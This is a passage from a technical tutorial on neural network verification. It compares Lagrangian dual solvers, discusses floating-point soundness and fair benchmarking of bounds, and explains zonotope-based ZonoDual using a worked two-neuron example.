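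A large ηₖ makes the inner problem easier by weakening the quadratic term, but it also limits the change in ρ. A small ηₖ has the opposite effects. Bunel and colleagues write that the quadratic term makes the inner problem strongly convex and that a high ηₖ strengthens this effect. The claim about ηₖ is true of the penalised dual, but not of L. L need not be strongly convex, since adding the same amount to both copies leaves the quadratic term unchanged. The method still works because it requires only that L be convex and quadratic.

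#### Frank–Wolfe steps with a closed-form size

The inner loop uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces L with its linear approximation at the current copies, minimises that approximation over the constraints, and moves part of the way towards the result. The gradient of L with respect to ẑᴮₖ is

gₖ = ρₖᵒˡᵈ + rₖ/ηₖ,

and with respect to ẑᴬₖ it is −gₖ. The linear problem is therefore the one already solved for q, with gₖ in place of ρₖ. The new point is a weighted average of two points that satisfy the block's constraints, so it satisfies them too. No projection is necessary, which is helpful because projecting onto a block would require the solver to handle all the neurons of a layer jointly.

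The solver takes these steps one block at a time. For block k, let ΔB and ΔA be the differences between the linear problem's solution and the current values of ẑᴮₖ and ẑᴬₖ₊₁. Moving a fraction γ of the way changes L by

γ(gₖᵀΔB − gₖ₊₁ᵀΔA) + (γ²/2)(‖ΔB‖²/ηₖ + ‖ΔA‖²/ηₖ₊₁).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction,

γ = (gₖ₊₁ᵀΔA − gₖᵀΔB)/(‖ΔB‖²/ηₖ + ‖ΔA‖²/ηₖ₊₁),

which the solver limits to the range from 0 to 1. The first block has no B copy, so its ΔB terms are absent. In the last block, gₙ = −1 and the output has no quadratic term. The solver updates gₖ as soon as a neighbouring block changes, which speeds up convergence but means that it has to process the blocks in order.

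The example again starts from ρ = (¼, ¼), with η = 4, the A copies equal to (1, 1) and the B copies equal to (2, 2). These copies already minimise L, so the first update gives ρ = ¼ + (2 − 1)/4 = ½ for both neurons, the same result as the supergradient step.

The methods differ at the next iteration. Now g = ½ + ¼ = ¾ for both neurons, and the linear problem moves each B copy from 2 to −2. The output computed from them would change from −4 to 0. The best fraction is

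γ = (−4 + 2 × ¾ × 4)/(2 × 16/4) = 2/8 = ¼.

Taking a quarter of the move brings each neuron to ẑ = 1 and z = 1.5, the point that limits the triangle relaxation. The copies now agree, so ρ stays at (½, ½) instead of moving to a worse value. The output at this point and q(½, ½) are both −3. No lower bound on the relaxed problem can exceed the output at a point that satisfies all the relaxed constraints, so the bound can't be improved and the solver has finished.

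#### Momentum

Bunel and colleagues speed up the method with momentum, which adds part of the previous change in ρ to the new one. With a coefficient θ between 0 and 1, the update is

πₖ = θπₖᵒˡᵈ + rₖ/ηₖ, and ρₖ = ρₖᵒˡᵈ + πₖ.

Momentum only adds a constant to L, so the inner minimisation doesn't change. However, ρ can now overshoot. In the example, the first update changed both multipliers by ¼. With θ = 0.3, the second update moves each another 0.075, to 0.575, even though the copies agree. The bound then falls to −3.45, so this solver should also keep its best bound.

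For bounds on image classifiers, Bunel and colleagues used θ = 0.3 and increased η linearly from 10 to 500, so the steps shrank. They made only two passes over the layers in each inner loop. Inside the complete verifier, they left out momentum and kept η at 100.

#### The reported bound must come from q

L is a guaranteed lower bound only at its exact minimum, and elsewhere it can be far too high. In the example, setting the inputs, copies and activations to zero satisfies every block and gives L = 0 for any ρ, although the network's output can be as low as −2.

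The solver therefore has to evaluate q at its multipliers and report that value. Even an exact minimum of L can be a looser bound than q. With ρ = (¼, ¼) and η = 4, the minimum of L is −3.25, while q at the updated multipliers is −3. The extra evaluation takes about as much computation as one inner pass. A version that updates all the blocks at once wouldn't need it, because solving every linear problem at the same g also computes q(g), which is a valid bound. The layer-by-layer version changes g between blocks, so its subproblem values come from different sets of multipliers.

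### Operator splitting

*DeepSplit* (Chen et al., 2021) instead splits a convex relaxation into smaller problems that often have closed-form solutions. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is an operator splitting method of this kind. It also uses an augmented Lagrangian, but it minimises exactly over one group of variables at a time.

A simple way to apply ADMM to the triangle relaxation is to give every linear layer and every activation layer its own copies of its inputs and outputs. The solver also keeps one shared vector for each ẑₖ and zₖ. Each iteration has three steps:

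- For each layer, project the copies onto the layer's own constraint. Their targets are the shared vectors, shifted by the multipliers.
- Set each shared vector to the average of its copies, again with shifts from the multipliers. For the input vector, project the result onto C.
- Change each multiplier in proportion to the remaining difference between a copy and its shared vector.

The projection for an activation layer consists of separate two-dimensional problems, because each neuron only needs the nearest point in its triangle. A linear layer is harder. Given targets p̄ for its input and r̄ for its output, the nearest pair with r = Wp + b is

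p = (I + WᵀW)⁻¹(p̄ + Wᵀ(r̄ − b)), r = Wp + b.

The matrix stays the same throughout, so a program can factorise it once and reuse the result. For a large convolutional layer, the full matrix may not fit in memory, in which case the solver needs a method that exploits the convolution's structure.

In the two-neuron example WᵀW = 2I, so applying the inverse means dividing by 3. Suppose the target input is (1, 0) and the target pre-activations are (2, 2), which no permitted input can produce. The projection gives p = (5/3, 0) and r = (5/3, 5/3). This pair satisfies the linear equation, but p is outside the box, so the next step has to correct it. ADMM may satisfy all the constraints together only in the limit. Before then, its objective value can be above or below the relaxed minimum, so it is not a safe bound. To get a safe bound at any stage, the solver can convert the multipliers for ẑₖ to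 the scale and sign that q uses and evaluate q at the converted values.

Chen and colleagues described convex relaxations as intractable even for networks of reasonable size, and reported that their ADMM method could solve one directly to high accuracy. The claim of intractability fits general-purpose solvers better than specialised dual methods, which Bunel and colleagues had run on GPUs a year earlier. Solving the relaxation more accurately closes only the optimality gap, so in the example even a perfect ADMM solution gives a bound of only −3.

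### Choosing a solver and a stopping point

The three methods solve for the same optimum, so in practice they differ in the work per iteration and the effort needed to get a usable bound. The ADMM column describes the simple version above.

| | Supergradient ascent | Proximal method | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work per iteration | One set of backward and forward products | Similar products for each inner pass, plus step sizes | Projections, including a linear system per linear layer |
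| Numbers kept per hidden neuron | 3 with Adam | 3, or 4 with momentum | 10, plus any factorised matrices |
| Parallel work on a GPU | Across problems, neurons and layers | Across problems and neurons, with layers in order | Across problems and layers, if the linear systems are manageable |
| Settings to tune | Step-size schedule | η, inner passes and momentum | Penalty weight |
| Valid bound when stopped | Comes with each iteration | Needs an evaluation of q | Needs an evaluation of q |

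The multipliers take little memory. For the test network with 3,172 hidden neurons, Bunel and colleagues processed 300 subproblems at once. Storing three numbers per neuron for each subproblem takes about 11 megabytes in single precision, the 32-bit format common on GPUs. Temporary results and larger batches for the intermediate bounds need more.

Each iteration of the proximal method takes longer, so Bunel and colleagues compared 100 proximal iterations with 160 supergradient iterations to equalize running time. In their tests on image classifiers, the proximal method still gave somewhat tighter bounds on average. It computes its fractions in closed form and so needs no step-size schedule, but η plays much the same role. Supergradient ascent is easier to program and to interrupt, so it is a sensible first choice.

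Any of these solvers can stop as soon as its reported bound proves the property. For example, to prove that y is always above −3.2, the solver from the earlier five-step table could stop after the fourth step, when its bound is −3.1. If the bound is still too low, it is less clear when to stop, because later iterations usually improve the bound less. De Palma and colleagues suggest plotting the bound against the number of iterations for one problem and choosing a fixed number of iterations near where the curve begins to flatten.

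A complete verifier can also spend its time on splitting the problem into more cases. De Palma and colleagues therefore start with few iterations and increase the number when

recent average gain from splitting < gain from extra iterations × (current time/longer time).

The rule uses one test subproblem to estimate the gain from extra iterations. Suppose that splitting has recently raised the bound by 0.1 on average, and that doubling the solver's running time raises the test bound by 0.3. The right-hand side is then 0.3/2 = 0.15, which exceeds 0.1, so the rule selects the longer run. One test subproblem may not represent the others, but a poor choice affects only the running time and the tightness of the bounds, which remain valid.

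### Recognising a failed run

Large steps can cause oscillation. Starting from (¼, ¼) with α = ½ and x₂ = 0 at every tie, plain supergradient ascent moves to (¾, ¾), then alternates forever between that point and (−¾, −¾). The bounds at these two points are −4.5 and −8.5, so it never improves on the initial −3.5. Oscillation shows up as a bound that jumps up and down and disagreements that keep changing sign. The usual remedy is to reduce the step size.

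Small steps are harder to diagnose because a slow solver can look as if it has converged. Suppose Adam starts from (¼, ¼) and its step size falls linearly from 0.001 to 0.0001 over 160 iterations, the schedule Bunel and colleagues used in their complete verifier. With x₂ = 0, both entries of s stay at 1, so each multiplier moves by exactly the step size at each iteration. Each moves only 0.088 in total, and the final bound is about −3.32. The curve flattens because the step size, and with it the gain per iteration, falls to a tenth of its initial value, while the slope of q never changes. Restarting with larger steps would show that the bound can still improve. This schedule is suitable only when the starting multipliers are close to good ones.

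A more reliable check is to compare q with the output at a point that satisfies all the relaxed constraints, as in the proximal example. If the two values are equal, q is optimal for the relaxed problem and further iterations can't improve it. Solving a few sample problems with a linear-programming solver gives the same information.

Infinite bounds usually mean that a box limit is missing. Without l and u, a hidden neuron's term in q is finite only when c ≤ ρ ≤ 0. In the two-neuron example c = 1, so no multiplier works. A program may show −∞, or "not a number" if it multiplies zero by an infinite limit. If it uses a very large finite limit, the bound will be valid but very negative. Fixing any of these problems requires proper intermediate bounds, so changing the step size won't help.

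### Rounding errors and the guarantee

All the proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) illustrates that the order of operations matters too, using the sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Computing it from left to right in double precision, with rounding down, gives 0 instead of 1 because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives the correct answer.

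Rounding can break a proof if the verifier computes q incorrectly or if the deployed network computes a different function from the one the verifier analysed. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), Jia and Rinard were the first to show that rounding in the network can lead complete verifiers to issue false certificates. They searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a tiny error can change the label. Later work built networks with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier still certified as robust. These cases were deliberately constructed, so they prove that the guarantee can fail but not that it often does.

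GPUs make the second problem harder because the order of additions may vary. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes, including parallel sums, merging several operations into one, and differences in scheduling. Some libraries always give the same result, but they are slower and take more engineering effort. Making results repeatable also doesn't make a proof about real numbers apply to rounded arithmetic.

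By weak duality, every ρ gives a valid bound, so the verifier's own rounding errors during the ascent only change which ρ the solver finds. The solver can therefore use fast, low-precision arithmetic for all its iterations, then evaluate q carefully once at the final multipliers. The verifier must subtract an allowance for rounding error from the result. The intermediate bounds need the same care, with l rounded down and u rounded up. Otherwise a box could exclude a value that the network takes, or a neuron that is sometimes off could appear to be always on.

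Standard error analysis gives a suitable allowance for a sum of m products. In single precision, the error is at most about m × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. For the 1,024-input layer in the smallest test network, that factor is about 0.00006, compared with about 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The estimate assumes ordinary single or double precision throughout, without overflow or underflow, so it doesn't cover GPU modes that reduce the precision of the inputs before multiplying them. A bound only 0.000001 above the threshold is therefore weak evidence if the program computed it in single precision without an allowance.

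Even a careful evaluation of q proves a property only of the real-number network. To cover the deployed network, the proof also needs a bound on that network's rounding errors and must leave a margin larger than the bound. Some verifiers account for rounding in the network, for example by translating it into C code and applying a program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. DeepPoly adds a rounding term for each operation. But *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* notes that the other symbolic verifiers, which often handle much larger networks, assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

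## Measuring tightness and cost fairly

Theorem 1 compares the two duals at the same multipliers, but anyone choosing a solver for a verifier needs to know which one gives the tightest bound in the time available. Researchers can find this out only by experiment, and the result depends on how they set it up. Bunel and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2020, and De Palma and colleagues repeated it with more methods a year later.

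### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, both methods must bound the same output of the same network over the same inputs, using the same intermediate bounds. In the two-neuron example, a perfect solver for the triangle relaxation returns −4 if the intermediate bounds on each pre-activation are −3 and 3. With intermediate bounds of −2 and 2, evaluating q at ρ = (¼, ¼) gives −3.5 without any optimisation. The second method's advantage comes entirely from its tighter intermediate bounds, which a comparison of only the final bounds would miss.

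A report should give the optimality gap and the relaxation gap separately, because only the optimality gap measures how well the solver being tested performs. Computing it requires the relaxation's best bound, which a linear-programming solver can find. The relaxation gap also requires the true minimum, which may take too long to compute.

Optimality gaps can't be compared between methods that use different relaxations. In the example, a method that returns −3 from the triangle relaxation has a gap of zero. Another method that returns −2.6 from a relaxation whose best bound is −2 has a gap of 0.6, even though its bound is tighter and closer to proving that y is always above −2.5.

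Comparing solvers by running time is fairer than comparing them by number of iterations. After five steps in the earlier table, the best bound was −3.0 on the decomposition dual and −3.7 on the Dvijotham dual. If a step on the decomposition dual takes 1.4 times as long, only three of its steps fit in the time of five steps on the Dvijotham dual, and they reach −3.2. The decomposition bound is still tighter, but the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5. The report should also state which work the running time includes, since intermediate bounds can take longer to compute than the output bound.

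A method's average gap may not reflect how it behaves on individual problems. Suppose method A has a gap of 0.1 on nine problems and 5 on the tenth, while method B has a gap of 0.3 on all ten. B has the better average, 0.3 against 0.59, although A is better on nine problems. If each proof needs a gap below 0.2, A proves nine properties and B none, but if a gap below 0.4 is enough, B proves all ten and A still proves nine.

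Plotting the whole distribution of gaps reveals outliers. A paired plot also shows which method has the smaller gap on each problem. Each problem is a point whose coordinates are the two methods' gaps, so points on the diagonal are ties. The same kind of plot works for running times.

An average is also misleading if each method's average covers different problems. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a technique that uses linear constraints to shrink the input region and tighten intermediate bounds during branch and bound. On the oval22 benchmark, adding it to an existing verifier raised the share of properties verified from 83% to 90% and the average number of subproblems per verified property from 16,615 to 18,891. The additional verified properties are probably harder, so the higher average doesn't mean the technique is less efficient.

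### The 2020 experiment

Bunel and colleagues computed bounds for a small convolutional network on images from the CIFAR-10 test set. The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, and ten outputs. It has 6,244 hidden neurons if it uses the padding that De Palma and colleagues list for this architecture. Bunel and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, and found each example with 50 gradient steps. They computed the bounds for changes of up to 12/255.

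For each image, Bunel and colleagues computed nine upper bounds, one per wrong label, on what they call the robustness margin, which is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's. They point out that a negative upper bound proves the network vulnerable, but the bound covers every image in the region, including the original, so a negative value would also mean that the network misclassifies the unperturbed image. Proving robustness requires a lower bound on the margin. The same solvers can compute one after a change of sign in the last layer, so the experiment is still a reasonable test of speed and tightness, though it does not measure how many images each method could certify.

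All the methods received the same intermediate bounds, from the combination of interval propagation and Wong and Kolter's method described earlier. The timings covered only the output bounds. By the neuron count above, the 2,148 neurons after the first hidden layer need 4,296 intermediate bounds per image, compared with nine output bounds. Computing the intermediate bounds is the same work for every method, so leaving it out doesn't change their order by speed, but it makes the relative differences in time look larger than they would be for a whole verification run.

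The reference value was the optimum of the triangle relaxation, which the commercial solver Gurobi computed. The published gaps are therefore only optimality gaps. Because the returned bounds are upper bounds, each gap is the bound minus the optimum. The experiment didn't measure the relaxation gap, so we can't tell from the results whether a smaller optimality gap would have settled more properties.

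The researchers chose the iteration counts so that the dual solvers took the same average time.

| Method | What it does | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | One backward pass | – | – |
| DSG+ | Ascent on the Dvijotham dual with Adam | 520 iterations | 1,040 iterations |
| Dec-DSG+ | DSG+, then one evaluation of q at the final μ | 520 iterations | 1,040 iterations |
| Supergradient | Ascent on the decomposition dual with Adam | 370 iterations | 740 iterations |
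| Proximal | Proximal method on the decomposition dual | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
| Gurobi | Solves the triangle relaxation to optimality | – | – |
| Gurobi with a time limit | Stops once it exceeds the time of 400 proximal iterations | – | – |

These counts imply that an iteration of supergradient ascent took about 1.4 times as long on the decomposition dual as on the Dvijotham dual, and that a proximal iteration took about 1.9 times as long as a supergradient iteration on the decomposition dual. Inside the complete verifier, both ratios were about 1.6. The relative time per iteration depends on the workload, which is another reason to match running times directly.

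Bunel and colleagues published the times and gaps as plots without a table of averages, so only approximate values are available. For the longer runs, the time axes of the paired plots cover about 1 to 4 seconds per image, so one iteration of supergradient ascent takes a few milliseconds. The gap axes are logarithmic, with marks at 0.1 and also at 0.01 in the plot that includes the proximal method.

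Wong and Kolter's method was by far the fastest of these, but its bounds were looser than those of the iterative solvers. With the same average running time, supergradient ascent on the decomposition dual gave consistently tighter bounds than DSG+. Both used Adam with the same step sizes, which the researchers describe as optimal for both, so the difference most likely comes from the choice of dual. The proximal method gave even tighter bounds on average, and its gaps were more spread out, with more very small ones.

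Gurobi was the slowest method. The time limit made its bounds much worse without a comparable speedup, because each iteration of its dual simplex method takes so long.

### One evaluation of q, or a whole run

By Theorem 1, the extra evaluation in Dec-DSG+ cannot loosen a bound, but it might leave the bound unchanged. In the experiment, it tightened most of the DSG+ bounds. Since q(μ) is the maximum of d(μ, λ) over λ, each improvement means that DSG+ had not found the best λ for its final μ.

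Optimising q from the start gave a tighter bound than Dec-DSG+ in the vast majority of cases, even though the solver had time for only 740 iterations instead of 1,040. The final evaluation corrects λ but not μ, which earlier steps had adapted to the wrong λ. Bunel and colleagues don't give exact percentages for either comparison. The few exceptions are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees nothing about q at a different ρ.

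Adding the evaluation to a verifier that already runs DSG+ is clearly worthwhile, since it takes roughly a thousandth as long as a 1,040-iteration run. There is little reason to optimise the Dvijotham dual first in a new verifier.

### A normally trained network

Bunel and colleagues repeated the test on a network they had trained with the same architecture but no robustness objective, and reduced the perturbation to 5/255. The advantage of the decomposition dual was even larger here, and DSG+ still returned rather loose bounds for some properties after 1,040 iterations.

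The researchers don't explain the difference, but wider intermediate bounds may be part of the reason. For fixed multipliers, the loss from a wrong λ grows in proportion to l and u. In the two-neuron example with μ = λ = ¼, the loss per neuron is 0.5 when the bounds are −2 and 2, and would be 1 if they were −4 and 4. A network not trained for robustness can amplify small input changes more, which widens the bounds and would increase the loss from the same error in λ.

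The proximal method again gave better bounds than supergradient ascent, but its gaps varied more and it took somewhat longer. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that this might reduce its advantage. Comparing only the averages would make the choice between the two solvers look easier than it is.

### The 2021 extension

De Palma and colleagues kept the network's layers the same, but added interval propagation and CROWN to the comparison and tested the iterative solvers at three time budgets instead of two. They also computed the intermediate bounds with CROWN instead of interval propagation, and let Gurobi start each of an image's nine linear programs from the solution of the previous one.

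The most informative change was to the starting point. In 2020, the researchers described starting the decomposition dual from Wong and Kolter's multipliers but did not say how they started DSG+. A poor initial λ could therefore have contributed to DSG+'s weak results, as it did in the two-neuron example. In 2021, all three iterative solvers started from CROWN's multipliers, where the two duals give the same bound, so none began with a tighter bound than the others.

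Supergradient ascent on the decomposition dual still gave consistently better bounds than DSG+, and the proximal method was again better on average. Dec-DSG+ improved on DSG+ but was less effective than optimising q directly. Dec-DSG+ could not improve on DSG+ at the start, so its later improvements must come from steps that moved μ and λ out of agreement. On the normally trained network, some DSG+ bounds remained loose after 1,040 iterations despite the better start.

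Interval propagation was the fastest method in this test, but its bounds were consistently very loose. A few iterations of the iterative solvers removed the loosest part of CROWN's distribution of bounds, and more iterations significantly improved the average. These gains took about a thousand times CROWN's running time. The extra time is wasted on a property that CROWN already proves, but when CROWN narrowly fails, a tighter bound may avoid splitting the problem into cases.

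### One GPU against four CPU cores

The dual solvers in both experiments ran on a GPU, while Gurobi ran on four CPUs or CPU cores. The 2020 paper does not name the processors, but the 2021 paper lists an Nvidia Titan V GPU and four cores of an Intel i9-7900X.

Bunel and colleagues concede that this may look unfair, but argue that parallelism and flexibility are a large part of their methods' advantage over standard solvers. De Palma and colleagues make the same argument. It is a good one for anyone who has a GPU and wants bounds quickly, because Gurobi could not use the GPU, and running the dual solvers without it would have removed one of the main reasons to design them.

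The argument does not show that the dual methods need less computation. Running time depends on the algorithm, the program and the processor, and this experiment can't separate their effects. The time limit on Gurobi has the same problem, because the researchers based it on the proximal method's running time on a GPU. These problems don't affect the ranking of DSG+, Dec-DSG+, supergradient ascent and the proximal method, because all four ran on the same GPU.

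*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), by several of the same researchers, comes closer to separating these effects because it also reports CPU runs of its dual solvers, on four cores of the same processor model that ran Gurobi. In these runs on the normally trained network, one solver produced better bounds than Gurobi in less time, and another was about as good. The GPU therefore did not account for the whole advantage in that test.

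This result does not settle the dispute over the other two experiments, because the solvers worked on a relaxation tighter than the triangle. Gurobi solved one linear program, added the most violated extra constraint for each neuron, and then solved a second program. For the triangle relaxation, the paper reports that dual solvers on a GPU came close to Gurobi's bounds in about a tenth of its time. The difference in hardware alone could plausibly explain that speedup.

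Another option is to match the cost of the hardware. For one group of its experiments, *Clip-and-Verify* ran all the tools on equal-cost machines with 32 virtual CPU cores and an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. In the 2021 experiment, a machine like this would let Gurobi solve an image's nine linear programs at the same time. Solving them in parallel would lose the time saved by starting each one from the previous solution, so the speedup might be less than ninefold.

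General-purpose linear-programming solvers can now use GPUs too. *GEAR* (2026), which applies verification bounds to general nonlinear optimisation, notes that solvers such as PDLP use them to speed up one large linear program, while its own method processes many small bounding problems in parallel. A verifier that splits a property into hundreds of cases also has many small bounding problems to solve. The 2020 test computed nine bounds per image, which probably leaves much of a GPU idle, so it may understate how much the dual solvers gain from a GPU inside branch and bound.

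*Fit-LRP* (2026), however, reports that an exact method on a CPU can outperform leading GPU-based branch-and-bound verifiers on unusually hard properties of cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. The method solves linear programs to find the best final linear bound, which greatly reduces the number of subproblems. The paper lists the lack of GPU support as a limitation. The result concerns different problems and whole verification runs, but it shows that a slower, tighter bound can save time overall.

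### How far the ranking extends

The researchers tuned their solvers on a small subset of the CIFAR-10 test images, and also used a subset to match the running times. This cannot make a bound invalid, but it could favour a method whose settings suited those images. The risk is probably small for other images on the same network, but greater for a new dataset. When *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* moved from CIFAR-10 to MNIST, it used step sizes ten times as large for one solver and proximal weights η a tenth as large.

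The same paper qualifies the proximal method's position at the top. It tested supergradient ascent on the dual of a different description of the triangle relaxation, known as the big-M form. This adds a variable a between 0 and 1 for each ambiguous ReLU, which represents how far the neuron is on, and replaces the triangle's upper side with

z ≤ ua and z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a).

In the two-neuron example, these become z ≤ 2a and z ≤ ẑ + 2 − 2a. Adding them and dividing by 2 removes a and gives z ≤ ẑ/2 + 1, the triangle's upper side. The relaxation's best bound is therefore still −3, and only the steps the solver takes towards it differ.

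On the first 2,567 test images for the normally trained network, the big-M solver gave better bounds on average than the proximal method in the same time, which the paper calls surprising. On the adversarially trained network, with 4,129 images, the two were competitive. The proximal method is therefore not necessarily the best available solver for the triangle relaxation. These results don't test the comparison with DSG+, which the paper left out because the 2020 experiment had already found it worse.

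Outside branch and bound, the evidence for how the two duals rank thus comes from closely related researchers, who tested one small architecture under two kinds of training. The advantage of removing λ might grow in a deeper network, where each λ depends on more multipliers that keep changing, but these bounding tests did not vary depth. The same researchers compared the duals inside branch and bound on networks of different width and depth, and supergradient ascent on the decomposition dual was again faster on average than DSG+. Newer work also uses other baselines. *Clip-and-Verify* is compared with β-CROWN and two later methods that add further constraints, on benchmarks that include larger image classifiers and a vision transformer. Its results provide little evidence of how DSG+ and the decomposition solvers would rank on those networks.

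## Replacing boxes with zonotopes inside the subproblems

In the two-neuron example, the decomposition dual's best bound with box limits is −3, so no solver for it can prove that y is always above −2.5. The boxes treat the neurons of a layer as independent. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with zonotopes, which keep some of the dependence between neurons. Its method, ZonoDual, uses the same copies and multipliers, but its best bound can be tighter than that of the triangle relaxation.

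### Zonotopes and the DeepZ construction

A zonotope is the set of all points

a + Ey, where every entry of y lies in [−1, 1].

The vector a is the centre, and the columns of the matrix E are the generators. A generator with several nonzero entries changes the values of several neurons together, which is how the zonotope represents dependence between them. In a box, E is diagonal, so each generator changes the value of only one neuron.

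The inputs of the running example already range over [−1, 1], so its pre-activations form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1). This is the diamond |ẑ₁| + |ẑ₂| ≤ 2, with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). It has half the area of the box and excludes (2, 2), the point that gives the interval bound of −4.

A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another one, with centre Wa + b and generator matrix WE. Minimising a linear function over a zonotope is also easy, because each entry of y goes to whichever end lowers the value:

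minimum of gᵀẑ = gᵀa − ‖Eᵀg‖₁.

(The paper prints a plus sign here, which gives the maximum.)

ReLUs need an approximation. Jordan and colleagues use DeepZ, which bounds each ambiguous neuron by the same two parallel lines of slope s = u/(u − l) as Wong and Kolter's method. ReLU(ẑ) − sẑ therefore lies between 0 and −sl, and DeepZ writes

z = sẑ − sl/2 − (sl/2)y′, with a new variable y′ in [−1, 1].

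The zonotope relaxation of the ReLU scales the neuron's row by s, shifts its centre and adds one generator. In the example, this gives z = ẑ/2 + ½ + ½y′ for each neuron. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the shift, which would limit each z to between −1.5 and 1.5, although z can reach 2 in the network.

Used alone, DeepZ bounds the example's output by −3, the same as Wong and Kolter's one-pass method. Jordan and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest box around the DeepZ zonotope in each layer has exactly the limits that Wong and Kolter's method computes. The zonotope gives each neuron the same range as this box but excludes some combinations of values that the box allows.

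### Why the best bound can improve

ZonoDual requires the B copy of each ẑₖ to lie in a zonotope Zₖ. Block Pₖ then has to minimise

ρₖᵀẑ − cₖᵀReLU(ẑ) over ẑ in Zₖ,

apart from a constant. Jordan and colleagues call this a ReLU program. Over a box it splits into one problem per neuron, but over a diamond the choice of ẑ₁ restricts ẑ₂.

At ρ = (0, 0), the example's ReLU program minimises −ReLU(ẑ₁) − ReLU(ẑ₂) over the diamond. The two ReLU outputs sum to at most |ẑ₁| + |ẑ₂| ≤ 2, so the bound is −2. This is the true minimum, and it proves the property without any optimisation.

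| ρ | Bound with the box | Bound with the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −4 | −2 |
| (¼, ¼) | −3.5 | −2 |
| (½, ½) | −3 | −2 |
| (¾, ¾) | −4.5 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | −6 | −4 |

The best bound depends on the blocks' convex hulls, by Guignard and Kim's theorem. With boxes, the hull in the example contains the point ẑ = (1, 1), z = (1.5, 1.5), which limits the bound to −3.

Adding the diamond to the triangle relaxation would not remove this point, since (1, 1) lies in the diamond and the relaxation already implies the constraint through ẑ = W₁x. The ReLU program does remove it, because it uses the convex hull of the whole layer's input-output pairs over the diamond. Every such pair satisfies z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. This inequality is linear, so it holds throughout the hull and excludes (1.5, 1.5).

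If the Dvijotham dual used the same zonotope for its pre-activations, its best bound would improve by the same amount.

This example is unusually easy because its zonotope is exact and setting ρ = 0 turns the ReLU program into the original problem. In a deeper network, DeepZ's approximations make the later zonotopes larger than the sets of activations the network can produce, so the multipliers have to enforce consistency between layers.

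### What holds for fixed multipliers

Suppose each zonotope lies inside the corresponding box. Then for every ρ, the zonotope dual is at least as large as the box dual, because minimising the same function over a smaller set can't give a lower value. The two bounds can be equal, although Jordan and colleagues describe theirs as tighter for any fixed ρ.

The comparison requires the same ρ for the box and the zonotope. At (1, 1) the diamond gives −4, which is looser than the −3 that the box gives at (½, ½). A zonotope solver that stops early could therefore return a worse bound than a converged box solver.

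The guarantee requires the zonotope to lie inside the box. Bunel and colleagues use the tighter of two box limits for each neuron, so part of a DeepZ zonotope may lie outside their box. Restricting the ReLU program to the intersection of the zonotope and the box restores the guarantee, and ZonoDual can do this.

Jordan and colleagues also use tighter boxes to improve the zonotopes themselves, by computing each neuron's s and error term from the narrower limits. The resulting zonotope is valid but, contrary to their claim, not always smaller. For example, if a neuron's zonotope is the interval [−2, 2], DeepZ gives an output range of [−1, 2]. If another method raises the neuron's lower limit to −1, s rises from ½ to ⅔ and the output range becomes [−4/3, 2], because s still multiplies the full original interval.

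### Why a ReLU program is hard

If a network with one hidden layer takes inputs from a box, its pre-activations form a zonotope, so verifying the network means solving a ReLU program over that zonotope, with ρ = 0. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks this shallow, so ReLU programs over zonotopes are also NP-hard.

Jordan and colleagues prove the converse, that any ReLU program can be turned into the verification of a network with one hidden layer. They do this by writing ẑ = a + Ey and replacing the linear term using ẑ = ReLU(ẑ) − ReLU(−ẑ). ZonoDual thus breaks a deep verification problem into several shallow ones, each of which may still be too hard to solve exactly.

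Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied how the difficulty depends on the number of inputs. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, a program can go through all the linear pieces in about nᵈ steps. They show that this running time is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time.

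In a ReLU program, the generators take the place of the inputs, and there may be thousands of them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the first zonotope has 784 generators. In the deepest convolutional network that Jordan and colleagues tested, up to 5,096 ambiguous neurons before the last hidden layer could each add another generator.

### Solving the neurons in pairs

ZonoDual avoids the full problem by dividing each layer's neurons into groups and minimising each group's terms separately. The sum of these minima is a valid lower bound, by the fact used to prove Theorem 1. Each group's zonotope is formed by keeping only that group's rows of a and E.

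Putting each neuron in its own group gives the smallest box around the zonotope, and putting the whole layer in one group gives the original ReLU program. Any other grouping gives a set that contains the zonotope and lies inside that box.

The main part of the algorithm uses pairs. The signs of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ determine which ReLUs are on, so a pair's objective is linear in each quadrant of the (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) plane. Its minimum must therefore be at a corner of the two-dimensional zonotope, at a point where the zonotope's boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin if the zonotope contains it.

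Finding the corners mainly requires sorting:

1. Reverse any generator that points left, which does not change the set.
2. Start at the leftmost corner, the centre minus the sum of the generators.
3. Add twice each generator in turn, from the steepest upward slope to the steepest downward slope. This traces the upper edge.
4. Reflect these corners through the centre to get the lower edge.

For the diamond, the procedure starts at (−2, 0), adds (2, 2) to reach (0, 2), then adds (2, −2) to reach (2, 0). Reflection gives the fourth corner, (0, −2). At ρ = (½, ½) the objective is −1 at all four corners and 0 at the origin. The input term is also −1, so the total is −2.

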